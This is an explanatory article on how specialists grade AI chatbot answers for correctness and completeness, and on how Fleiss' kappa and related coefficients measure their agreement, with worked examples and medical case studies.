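# Fleiss' kappa and expert grading of AI outputs: agreement on correctness and completeness

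## What do experts judge when they grade an AI's answers?

In expert grading, people with specialist knowledge read an AI system's answers and grade each one. Researchers use this method mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when a question has no single correctly worded answer. A program can mark a multiple-choice exam by comparing letters, but a paragraph on whether a patient may stop taking a drug is harder to mark because many different answers would be acceptable and a bad one can fail in several ways.

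Experts often grade the same answer differently. Fleiss' kappa measures how much a fixed number of graders agree beyond what chance would produce, and researchers often publish it alongside the grades. To interpret kappa, a reader has to know what the experts judged and on what scale. Most published examples come from medicine.

### A typical study

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a now-common design in *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education*. They collected 30 questions that families ask about pectus excavatum, a deformity in which a child's breastbone sinks inward. They put each question to five chatbots, each time in a new conversation, with web search off and a limit of 300 Chinese characters per answer. Six surgeons from three hospitals read all 150 answers in random order, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Each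 surgeon independently gave every answer separate grades from 1 to 6 for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

In measurement terms, each surgeon is a rater. An item is one thing the raters grade, usually one answer on one dimension, so this study has 450 items with six grades each. The rubric is the scale and written definitions that raters use to assign grades. In Shi and colleagues' rubric, a 4 for completeness means that some important information is missing, and a 3 means that several important points are missing. The researchers also listed the key points for each question beforehand, using clinical guidelines, so that all six surgeons had the same reference.

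Other studies use different designs, and many have fewer raters. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025, all but one of which tested a version of ChatGPT. Forty-seven studies had panels of five or fewer raters, including 22 with only one or two. Five-point scales were the most common format. Accuracy was the most commonly graded dimension, assessed in 56 studies, while 37 assessed completeness.

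Correctness, which many medical studies call accuracy, is whether what an answer says is true. Most of the studies in the review asked raters whether the facts were right, but twelve asked whether the answer matched clinical guidelines or the medical literature. An answer can match a guideline and still be wrong if newer evidence has made the guideline out of date.

An answer is complete if it contains everything it should for its question and reader. Definitions of completeness vary more. Yang and colleagues sorted them into three groups: covering the essential points (23 studies), giving enough information (13) and going into detail (6). Some studies used more than one. An answer of three well-chosen sentences could do well on the first definition and badly on the last. Five of the 71 studies did not define their dimensions, so raters had to supply their own meanings.

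### The template of 2023

An early study of ChatGPT introduced a pair of scales that later medical studies copied. It appeared as a preprint in February 2023, titled *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of AI-Generated Medical Responses* (Johnson, Goodman and colleagues), and in a journal that October as *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues). The study tested GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

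The researchers recruited 33 physicians from 17 specialties at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Nearly all wrote six questions in their own field, choosing ones with clear and uncontroversial answers in the guidelines. Half the questions called for a yes-or-no or right-or-wrong answer, and half for a description or a list. One investigator typed them all into ChatGPT, and each physician graded the answers to their own questions, 180 in total. Two senior authors wrote and graded 104 more, on melanoma, immunotherapy and common conditions.

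The scales ran as follows.

| Grade | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely incorrect | Incomplete: significant parts are missing |
| 2 | More incorrect than correct | Adequate: every aspect covered, with the minimum needed |
| 3 | About as much correct as incorrect | Comprehensive: every aspect covered, plus more than the rater expected |
| 4 | More correct than incorrect | |
| 5 | Nearly all correct | |
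| 6 | Completely correct | |

The accuracy and completeness scales are both ordinal, meaning the grades have an order but the steps between them need not be equal. On the completeness scale, the step from 1 to 2 separates incomplete answers from complete ones, while the step from 2 to 3 only adds extra context. Goodman and colleagues conceded that the difference between a 4 and a 5 for accuracy may be small, and that physicians may differ in such judgments.

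Under the rubric, physicians did not grade an answer for completeness if they had given it a 1 for accuracy, because there is little point in asking whether a wholly wrong answer is thorough. This rule excluded 15 of the 180 answers in the main set from completeness grading. Of the rest, 96 received the top grade for completeness, 47 the middle one and 22 the lowest.

The review by Yang and colleagues includes four studies that combine a six-point scale with a three-point one.

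### One answer, two grades

One question, from an infectious disease specialist, asked which oral antibiotics can treat MRSA, a staphylococcus that resists many common antibiotics. ChatGPT listed doxycycline, clindamycin, tetracycline, minocycline, linezolid, daptomycin and telavancin. It added that laboratory tests of the bacterium should guide the choice and that a specialist should be involved.

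The physician gave this answer a 3 for accuracy and a 1 for completeness, and explained why. Some of the listed drugs do not come in oral form (daptomycin and telavancin are given intravenously). The list also left out trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, one of the most important oral treatments.

These are separate faults. Removing the two intravenous drugs would leave only correct names, but a doctor who relied on the list would still miss a leading option. Adding the missing drug would fix that, but the list would still include two drugs that can't be taken by mouth. Raters also find the faults in different ways. Anyone who knows the drugs can spot the intravenous ones by reading the list, but a rater notices the omission only by already having the missing drug in mind.

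The preprint has more lopsided cases. One physician asked whether doctors can still treat a patient who is allergic to a medication. ChatGPT replied briefly that they can, by choosing another drug or giving the same one under close supervision, and that the patient might need to carry an epinephrine injector. The answer got a 4 for accuracy, "more correct than incorrect", and the lowest grade for completeness. The reverse happened when ChatGPT was asked whether treating early-stage mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin, improves survival. It said yes and discussed guidelines, therapies and follow-up at length. The answer got a 2 for accuracy and a 3 for completeness, presumably because the opening yes was wrong but the rest covered everything a reader might want to know.

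In the main set, the two grades were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.4, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

Some studies grade correctness and completeness on a single scale, which loses information. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, three urologists chose among four grades: correct and comprehensive, correct but inadequate, a mixture of correct and incorrect, and completely incorrect. The MRSA answer would get the third grade because of the intravenous drugs, and that grade would not record the missing antibiotic. A scale can also mix correctness with the seriousness of an error. In *Performance of a Small Language Model Versus a Large Language Model*, three glaucoma specialists graded "accuracy" from 1 to 3, but the difference between a 1 and a 2 was whether an error could seriously mislead or harm a patient. Two specialists who spotted the same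 mistake could therefore give different grades if they disagreed about the danger.

### Why researchers measure agreement

A grade should depend on the answer, not on who rated it. In the main set of the 2023 study, only one rater graded each answer, so the data cannot show whether another rater would also have given the MRSA answer a 3.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of physicians' and a chatbot's advice on drug treatment, shows how much the choice of evaluator can matter. Three evaluators, whom the researchers classed as beginner, advanced and expert, read the same 70 chatbot answers and found factual errors in 32, 23 and 39 of them respectively. With only one evaluator, the study would have reported an error rate of 46%, 33% or 56%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to Fleiss' kappa and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.486 for the detection of errors,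 and the researchers called that insufficient.

The same three evaluators almost always agreed, however, on which of two answers was better. They preferred the physician's answer in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases, and alpha was 0.943. The study's main finding, that the physicians did better, therefore holds whichever evaluator one trusts, but the chatbot's error rate depends on the evaluator. A measure of agreement applies only to the particular judgment and set of answers it was calculated from, and the same experts may disagree when asked to judge something else.

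Agreement measures reliability, the extent to which repeating a measurement, here with other raters, would give the same result. Validity is the extent to which a rating measures what it is supposed to measure. High agreement is good evidence of reliability but much weaker evidence of validity, because raters can agree and all be wrong. For example, if five cardiologists learned the same guideline and a later trial overturned the dose it recommends, all five may well give the top grade for accuracy to an answer that wrongly repeats the old dose.

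Shared reading habits could have a similar effect. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that physicians rated short answers by doctors as less correct than longer ones by language models. The difference vanished when they graded single sentences, and the researchers suspect that raters had mistaken length for substance. If all the raters shared this bias, it would not show up as disagreement. The same is true of an important omission from a shared list of key points, such as the one the chest surgeons used, because every rater who follows the list will tend to overlook it.

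Low agreement between raters makes the average of their grades hard to interpret. If one rater calls an answer incomplete and another calls it comprehensive, either someone has misjudged it or the two mean different things by completeness.

The word "reliability" causes some confusion in this literature. Yang and colleagues use it to mean the trustworthiness of the model's answers, which includes accuracy and completeness, and the titles of both 2023 papers apply it to the chatbot. A paper can therefore report assessing reliability without having compared one rater with another.

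### How often studies report agreement

Studies that use expert graders often do not report how well the graders agreed. Bologna and colleagues looked at 14 studies in which experts graded answers to clinical questions, and only four, including the 2023 preprint, reported a measure of agreement. Only one of the 14 had released the individual grades, which would let others calculate agreement themselves. The 14 studies came from a survey of related work, not a systematic search, so the exact proportion is only a rough guide.

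*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit outside medicine, supports the same conclusion. It used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers usually reported where the annotators came from (90% of tasks) and what expertise they had (87%), but released the guidelines for only 34% of tasks and described any annotator training for only 19%. They also often omitted agreement values. Papers that used people to evaluate a model documented the work less fully than papers that used them to build a dataset, even though human grades are often the main evidence for an evaluation paper's claim.

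An average grade published without a measure of agreement hides how much the raters disagreed. Three raters who all give an answer a 4 produce the same mean as three who give it a 2, a 4 and a 6. A consensus grade hides disagreement too. The glaucoma study used the majority's grade for each answer, or the lowest grade if all three specialists differed, but the researchers also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which gives readers some idea of how much the specialists disagreed. Researchers can report agreement in more detail with little extra work. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, four clinicians graded answers on six measures, including accuracy, completeness and safety, and the researchers published a separate Fleiss' kappa for each, with a confidence interval. A single pooled kappa could not have shown whether the clinicians agreed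 more on some measures than on others.

### Checklists and AI judges

A checklist is a rubric made of separate yes-or-no criteria, often written for one question, that replaces a single overall grade for each dimension. For the MRSA answer, the criteria might be whether the list includes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and whether every drug on it comes in oral form. Few health care studies use a checklist alone; Yang and colleagues counted two among their 71.

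An AI judge is a language model that grades the outputs of language models, usually following written instructions much like those given to human raters. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found that 46% of the 2025 text-generation conference papers they analyzed used AI judges, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of that year's papers compared the AI judge's grades with those of people.

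## What does Fleiss' kappa measure, and how is it calculated?

Fleiss' kappa is raw agreement, the share of rater pairs that give the same grade, corrected for chance. The correction is needed because experts sometimes match by luck. Two people who tossed coins to decide whether each AI answer was complete would agree on about half of the answers, and two who rolled dice to grade on a six-point scale would agree on about one in six. A raw agreement of 60% would therefore be only slightly above chance on the yes-or-no question but well above it on the six-point scale.

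Joseph Fleiss introduced the statistic in 1971 in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*. It works for any fixed number of raters, whereas Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure at the time, could compare only two. Fleiss illustrated it with 30 psychiatric patients, each diagnosed by six psychiatrists. According to R Documentation's *Psychiatric diagnoses provided by different raters*, the psychiatrists varied from patient to patient, and the five categories were depression, personality disorder, schizophrenia, neurosis and other. Moss (2024), in *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters*, notes that Fleiss took the data from an earlier study and removed some ratings so that every patient had exactly six. All six psychiatrists agreed on five patients, while for eight patients no more than three agreed on any diagnosis. Kappa for these ratings was 0.43.

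### The formula

The calculation starts from a table with one row for each item and one column for each grade. Each cell holds the number of raters who gave that item that grade, without identifying them.

With *n* raters, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of raters for each item. If *x* of them chose a particular grade, *x*(*x* − 1)/2 pairs agree on it. Adding up the agreeing pairs over all the grades and dividing by the total number of pairs gives the agreement on one item:

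agreement on one item = sum of *x*(*x* − 1) over all grades ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)

The mean of this figure over all items is the observed agreement, P<sub>o</sub>, which is the same thing as raw agreement.

Chance agreement, P<sub>e</sub>, comes from the column totals. Pool all the grades that all raters gave and work out the proportion *p* that falls on each grade. Two grades drawn at random from this pool would both be a given grade with probability *p*², so the probability that they match is:

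P<sub>e</sub> = sum of *p*² over all grades

Kappa combines the two:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

The numerator is how far the raters got above chance, and the denominator is how far they could have got.

### A worked example

Suppose three experts grade ten answers for completeness, where 1 means incomplete, 2 adequate and 3 comprehensive.

| Answer | Raters giving 1 | Raters giving 2 | Raters giving 3 | Agreement |
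|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| F | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| G | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| I | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| J | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

For answer C, two experts chose a 3 and one chose a 2, so only one of the three possible pairs of experts agrees. The formula gives the same result: (0 × −1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 1) ÷ (3 × 2) = 1/3. Four answers have full agreement, which counts as 1, and six have agreement of 1/3, for a total of 6. Dividing this total by the ten answers gives an observed agreement of 0.60.

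The experts gave 30 grades in all: six 1s, twelve 2s and twelve 3s. The proportions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.36. Kappa is therefore:

κ = (0.60 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 0.24 ÷ 0.64 = 0.375

The experts achieved 37.5% of the possible agreement above chance. Kappa can also be calculated from disagreement. The experts disagreed in 40% of pairs, and chance would have produced disagreement in 64%, so kappa is 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.64, or 0.375.

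For each of these ten answers, at least two of the three experts gave the same grade, so a paper could truthfully report a majority grade for 100% of them, even though all three experts agreed on only 40%. Fleiss' kappa is based on pairs, so it counts a two-to-one split as partial agreement. Hubert's kappa counts only unanimous grades as agreement, and Moss found that it is 0.166 on the psychiatric data, where Fleiss' kappa is 0.43.

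The chance term is a baseline for comparison, not an estimate of how often the experts guessed. Kilem Gwet is among the statisticians who object to this baseline. He argues that using every grade to calculate chance agreement amounts to treating all grades as random, including those the experts chose with good reason. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) discuss his criticism in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories*. The choice of baseline matters most when nearly all items receive the same grade.

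### What the calculation assumes

Fleiss' kappa requires every item to have the same number of ratings. When experts skip answers or run out of time, researchers must drop every item with a missing grade. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) tested the effect by deleting data at random from simulated sets of 100 items. The effect was negligible with 10% of the data missing, but with half missing, kappa was about 25% too low in all three scenarios they tried. If five raters each lose half their grades at random, only about three items in a hundred still have all five grades, so few items are left for calculating kappa.

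Krippendorff's alpha needs only two ratings per item, and in the same simulations it stayed within 1% of the true value even with half the data missing. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' abilities in second-language education, used alpha because only 60% of its items had reached the target of three raters. When no grades are missing and the categories have no order, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly the same. On the ten answers above, alpha is 0.396 and kappa is 0.375, and the gap shrinks as the number of grades grows.

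Each rater must also choose exactly one category per item. If experts could tick several faults for the same answer, such as a wrong dose and a missing warning, the ordinary formula would not apply. Moons and Vandervieren developed a more general version for such cases.

Fleiss' kappa also treats raters as interchangeable. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) explain in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that the raters should be a random selection from a larger group. Fleiss' psychiatrists, who differed from patient to patient, fit this description better than the usual panel in a study of AI answers, where the same few specialists grade everything. Researchers can still calculate kappa for a fixed panel, but it won't show whether one specialist is consistently stricter than the rest, because the table of counts doesn't record who gave each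 rating.

Finally, the order of the grades does not affect kappa. A 1 and a 3 count as the same disagreement as a 2 and a 3. In the worked example, no two experts were more than one step apart, yet kappa would be the same if the labels "incomplete" and "adequate" were swapped.

### Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa

With two raters, Fleiss' kappa reduces to Scott's pi, which the psychologist William Scott proposed in 1955. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa is not an extension of Cohen's kappa, and Zapf and colleagues write "Fleiss' K" to avoid spreading that misconception.

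Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa use the same general formula and the same observed agreement, but they calculate chance agreement differently. Scott's pi uses the pooled proportions of both raters, while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own proportions. Suppose one expert calls eight of ten answers complete, and a second expert calls only four of those eight complete and none of the others. They agree on six answers, so observed agreement is 0.60. Together they said "complete" 12 times out of 20, so chance agreement for Scott's pi is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and pi is 0.17. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, and kappa is 0.29.

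Cohen's kappa is higher because its baseline allows for the difference in strictness. If any expert from the same field might grade the next answer, that difference is part of the unreliability, and Fleiss' pooling makes sense. If the study concerns only these two experts, Cohen's approach is easier to justify, and Conger's kappa extends it to larger panels. The choice often makes little difference, because the two approaches give almost identical results whenever all the raters use the grades in similar proportions. Moss compared them on grades from four pathologists and got almost identical results.

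### What 1, 0 and negative values mean

A kappa of 1 means the raters agree on every item. But if all raters give every answer the same grade, chance agreement is also 1, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and kappa is undefined.

A kappa of 0 means that observed agreement equals chance agreement. In the worked example, 36% of pairs would still agree, but the experts' grades would match no more often on the same answer than on two different answers picked at random.

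A kappa below 0 means that raters agree less often than chance would predict. This can happen without anyone grading carelessly. For example, if two experts give every answer a 3 and a stricter third expert gives every answer a 2, observed agreement is 1/3, chance agreement is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, and kappa is −0.5.

Moons and Vandervieren point out that the minimum of Fleiss' kappa with *n* raters is −1/(*n* − 1), which is −1 for two raters, −0.5 for three and −0.2 for six. Textbooks and articles often give the range of kappa as −1 to 1, but the minimum is −1 only for two raters.

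The minimum exists because the raters' disagreements also affect the chance baseline. If you draw two of the *n* grades for a single answer at random, putting the first back before drawing the second, you will draw the same rater's grade twice one time in *n*, and those draws always match. Mismatches are therefore (*n* − 1)/*n* times as frequent as they are between two different raters. The pooled grades from all the answers are at least as varied as the grades for a single answer are on average, so chance disagreement is never less than (*n* − 1)/*n* of observed disagreement. Since kappa equals 1 minus observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement, it cannot fall below 1 − *n*/(*n* − 1), which is −1/(*n* − 1). With two raters, observed disagreement can be at most twice chance disagreement, so the minimum is −1, and it rises with each additional rater.

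### How precise is a kappa?

A kappa calculated from ten answers estimates how well the experts would agree over many answers of the same kind, and the estimate can be rough. If the expert who gave answer C a 2 had given it a 3, that single grade out of 30 would have raised kappa from 0.375 to 0.48.

Many papers report a p-value for kappa, from a test of whether the true value is zero. A significant result shows only that the grades are related to the answers, which is very little to expect of specialists grading in their own field. With enough items, even weak agreement is statistically significant. For 300 answers graded by three experts in the proportions of the worked example, a kappa of 0.1 would be about four standard errors above zero.

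A confidence interval is more useful because it gives a range of plausible values, but the most widely available formula for it is wrong. *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* (Gwet, 2020) traces the problem to a standard error formula that Fleiss and two colleagues published in 1979 to replace an incorrect one in Fleiss' 1971 paper. They derived the new formula on the assumption that raters agree only by chance, so it is suitable only for testing that assumption. It depends on the proportions of the grades, not on how much the raters agreed. Researchers nevertheless used it for confidence intervals, and statistical software, including SPSS, probably helped spread the mistake.

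Gwet tested confidence intervals from the 1979 formula on a simulated population of 3,500 items, seven raters and five categories, in which the true kappa was 0.56. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of samples. In 100,000 samples of ten items, the 1979 formula's intervals contained it only 60.1% of the time, and with 50 items only 55.8%. Intervals from Gwet's own formula, which uses the variation in agreement from item to item, contained it 93.0% of the time with ten items and 94.9% with 50.

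The two formulas lead to different conclusions about the ten answers in the worked example. The 1979 formula gives a standard error of 0.13, so the kappa of 0.375 is 2.8 standard errors above zero, which is clearly significant. Gwet's formula gives a standard error of 0.18 and a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.78, so the ten answers are compatible with anything from almost no agreement beyond chance to very good agreement.

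Zapf and colleagues tested another remedy, the bootstrap. A computer draws a sample of items at random from the original ones, allowing repeats and keeping all the grades for each item together. It recalculates kappa, repeats the process many times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Their simulations covered 81 scenarios, with 50, 100 or 200 items, 3, 5 or 10 raters, 2, 3 or 5 categories and true kappas from 0.40 to 0.93. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each scenario and drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from each dataset.

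Intervals from the 1979 formula, which the researchers call asymptotic because it relies on large samples, contained the true value too rarely in most scenarios, even with 1,000 items. Bootstrap intervals contained it close to the intended 95% of the time, especially with 200 items, but did somewhat less well with three raters than with five or ten. The simulations used at least 50 items, and many studies of AI answers have fewer. Moss found that transforming kappa mathematically before calculating the limits improves intervals for small samples.

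Zapf and colleagues also compared the two kinds of interval on real data, from four pathologists who examined 50 breast cancer biopsies:

| Feature assessed | Categories | Kappa | Asymptotic interval | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estrogen receptor score | 2 | 0.88 | 0.76–0.99 | 0.65–1.00 |
| HER-2 status | 3 | 0.77 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.58–0.90 |
| MIB-1 status | 2 | 0.66 | 0.55–0.78 | 0.51–0.80 |
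| MIB-1 proliferation rate | 10 | 0.20 | 0.15–0.25 | 0.12–0.28 |

The bootstrap interval is wider in every row, and for HER-2 status the difference could change a conclusion. The asymptotic interval would support a claim that the true kappa is above 0.6, but the bootstrap interval would not.

Researchers have been slow to adopt good practice in reporting agreement. Zapf and colleagues found 52 articles in five leading epidemiology journals, from 2010 to early 2016, that reported kappa or alpha in connection with agreement or reliability. Eighteen gave no confidence interval, and only two said they used the bootstrap. Some recent AI research does better. For example, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports Fleiss' kappa with a bootstrap interval for unordered categories and uses Krippendorff's alpha for ordered ones.

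When one panel grades every answer, the bootstrap resamples the answers but keeps the same experts, so the interval reflects only how much kappa might change with other answers. Three different experts might agree much more or much less, and measuring that difference would require a study with more raters.

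## What counts as a high or a low kappa?

Researchers often describe kappa values in words using a table that the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents both this table and a slightly different one by the statistician Douglas Altman (1991).

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good |
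| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| Below 0 | Poor | (no label) |

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the same patient records into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients. Cohen's kappa is 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients. Both values are "fair" in the table, although the neurologists disagreed on more than half of the patients in each group.

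The labels came to be used beyond their original example, and by 1999 they had become standards in the literature, according to *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999). The paper repeats a coarser scale from a 1981 textbook by Fleiss, in which a kappa above about 0.75 is excellent, below about 0.40 is poor, and anything between is fair to good.

Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha for the systematic coding of texts, set a stricter standard in his textbook *Content Analysis*. He advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.800. Landis and Koch would call a value of 0.70 "substantial", but Krippendorff would draw only tentative conclusions from it. He added that the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. A study whose error rate will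 decide whether a hospital adopts a chatbot needs higher agreement than a pilot study.

Kappa also depends on the number of grades. *Measurement in Health and Disease* explains that merging neighboring grades on an ordered scale tends to raise kappa. In the earlier example of ten answers graded for completeness, merging "adequate" with "comprehensive" raises kappa from 0.375 to 0.58, and the label from "fair" to "moderate", although no expert has changed a grade.

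Wong and colleagues (2021), cited in James's *Counting on Consensus* (2026), consider fixed thresholds too rigid for complex or subjective tasks and propose replacing them with benchmarks from replication. A second pool of raters repeats the task, and researchers compare agreement within each pool with agreement between the pools. If two panels of surgeons each reach a kappa of 0.45 and agree with each other about as well, 0.45 may be close to the highest agreement that task and rubric allow. If the surgeons agree well within each panel but not between panels, the panels probably have different standards, which researchers could not detect from a single kappa.

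Replicating a study takes more work than looking up a label for its kappa, and it shows only what kappa is normal for the task. For example, raters may consistently reach 0.45 on a task where patient care requires 0.80.

### How skew lowers kappa

Grades are skewed when most items receive the same grade. This is common in studies of capable AI systems, because most of their answers are good.

Suppose three experts judge ten answers as correct or incorrect. All three call eight of the answers correct. On each of the other two, one expert dissents and says "incorrect". The eight unanimous answers have an agreement of 1 and the two split answers have 1/3, so raw agreement is (8 + 2/3) ÷ 10 = 0.867. Of the 30 verdicts, 28 are "correct" and two are "incorrect", so chance agreement is 0.933² + 0.067² = 0.876. Kappa is:

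κ = (0.867 − 0.876) ÷ (1 − 0.876) = −0.07

This kappa is "poor" on Landis and Koch's scale, even though two of these experts would give the same verdict 87% of the time. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox.

Chance agreement is 0.876, only 0.124 below perfect agreement, so a few disagreements can reduce kappa to zero. If the experts had instead unanimously called four answers correct and four incorrect, and split on two more, with a majority for correct on one and for incorrect on the other, raw agreement would still be 0.867. But chance agreement would be 0.5, and kappa would be 0.73.

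When verdicts are heavily skewed toward one category, kappa depends mainly on whether the experts single out the same few answers. In the original example, the two "incorrect" verdicts fell on different answers. If two experts had instead called the same answer incorrect, and everyone had accepted the other nine, there would still be 28 "correct" and two "incorrect" verdicts, but kappa would be 0.46.

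In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) analyzed the effect for two raters who judge independently and recognize both categories equally well. Their raw agreement depends only on their accuracy, while kappa also depends on the share of items in each category. For experts who are each right 95% of the time, Gwet's formulas give the following values.

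| Share of answers that are correct | Raw agreement | Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 | Almost perfect |
| 90% | 0.905 | 0.61 | Substantial |
| 95% | 0.905 | 0.45 | Moderate |
| 98% | 0.905 | 0.25 | Fair |
| 99% | 0.905 | 0.14 | Slight |

The same experts, grading equally well, would receive five different labels. Improving the chatbot could therefore lower its graders' kappa, so comparing kappas between an old model and a new one is of little use for judging the graders unless the mix of grades is similar.

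If one of two raters gives every item the same grade, Cohen's kappa is 0 no matter how often the two agree. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports this result for some of its checks. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the published kappa is 0.00 for both. The second zero probably stands in for an undefined value.

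### Randolph's kappa and Gwet's AC1

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that chance agreement comes from a model of how raters would assign labels without the kind of agreement under study, not from observation. Two popular alternatives to kappa keep its general formula but replace that model.

Justus Randolph's free-marginal kappa, proposed in 2005, assumes that a rater choosing by chance would pick every category equally often. With two categories, chance agreement is 1/2, and for the ten answers above:

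(0.867 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.73

The argument for this baseline is that nobody told the experts how many answers to call correct. Fleiss' formula takes the total of 28 "correct" verdicts as fixed and calculates how often the experts would agree if the verdicts were shuffled. That suits raters who must fill a quota better than raters who are free to call every answer correct.

The drawback is that Randolph's kappa depends only on raw agreement and the number of categories. With two categories, it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1. Adding a "partly correct" option that no expert ever uses would lower chance agreement to 1/3 and raise Randolph's kappa from 0.73 to 0.80. Fleiss' kappa would not change, because an unused category adds nothing to its chance term.

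Gwet's AC1 (AC stands for "agreement coefficient") defines chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that raters classify most items with certainty and guess only on some. Raters agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses and their verdicts still match. With two categories, Gwet puts the probability of a match after a guess at 1/2.

The probability of guessing is harder to find, because nobody records which verdicts were guesses. Gwet estimates it from how evenly the verdicts spread over the categories. If *p* is the share of "correct" verdicts, their variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the largest possible variance, which pure coin-tossing would produce, is 1/4. The ratio of the two is 4*p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying by 1/2 gives:

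chance agreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For the ten answers, the estimated probability of a guess is 4 × 0.933 × 0.067 = 0.249, so chance agreement is 0.124 and AC1 is:

(0.867 − 0.124) ÷ (1 − 0.124) = 0.85

With two categories, AC1's chance agreement is 1 minus that of Fleiss' kappa, so here it is 0.124 for AC1 and 0.876 for kappa. Skew therefore moves the two coefficients in opposite directions. If the share of correct answers went from 50% to 99%, AC1 for the experts who are right 95% of the time would rise from 0.81 to 0.89, while kappa would fall from 0.81 to 0.14.

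In Gwet's main example, two raters assessed 125 people. Both found a trait in 118 people and they disagreed about the other seven, so raw agreement was 94.4%. The two-rater form of Fleiss' kappa is −0.03, while AC1 is 0.94. Gwet finds the kappa value counterintuitive and shows that, under the guessing model, AC1 is close to the true reliability when a trait is very rare or very common. Konstantinidis, Le and Gao (2022), cited in *Multi-Label Agreement*, ran simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and they recommend AC1 for small, skewed samples.

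Much of the case for AC1 rests on the guessing model, which assumes that a verdict given with certainty is always right. Under that assumption, two confident experts can never disagree, but specialists can confidently hold different views of what an answer should include. The model also treats an even split of verdicts as a sign of guessing, even when half of the answers really are bad. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's chance agreement cannot exceed 0.5, even if some raters classify completely at random.

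If each of the three experts ignored the answers and marked one in 15 "incorrect" at random, their expected raw agreement would be 0.876. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0, a Randolph's kappa of 0.75 and an AC1 of 0.86. Randolph's kappa and AC1 would both be slightly higher than for the experts in the example. Gwet's model assumes that a grader who guesses would mark half of the answers incorrect, so it would class most of these random verdicts as certain.

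Vach and Gerke (2023) argue that AC1 relies on a different model from kappa, so replacing kappa with AC1 does not give a better estimate of the same quantity. Geijer and colleagues add that the two are not comparable and that Landis and Koch's labels are inappropriate for AC1. A paper that switches to AC1 after a disappointing kappa and then calls the result "substantial" wrongly treats AC1 as a corrected kappa and misapplies those labels.

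The better coefficient depends on what the grades are for. AC1 and raw agreement suit readers who want to know how often a second expert would repeat a verdict on a typical answer. Kappa is more useful for judging whether experts can tell bad answers from good ones, which safety evaluators usually need to know.

### Skew in three studies

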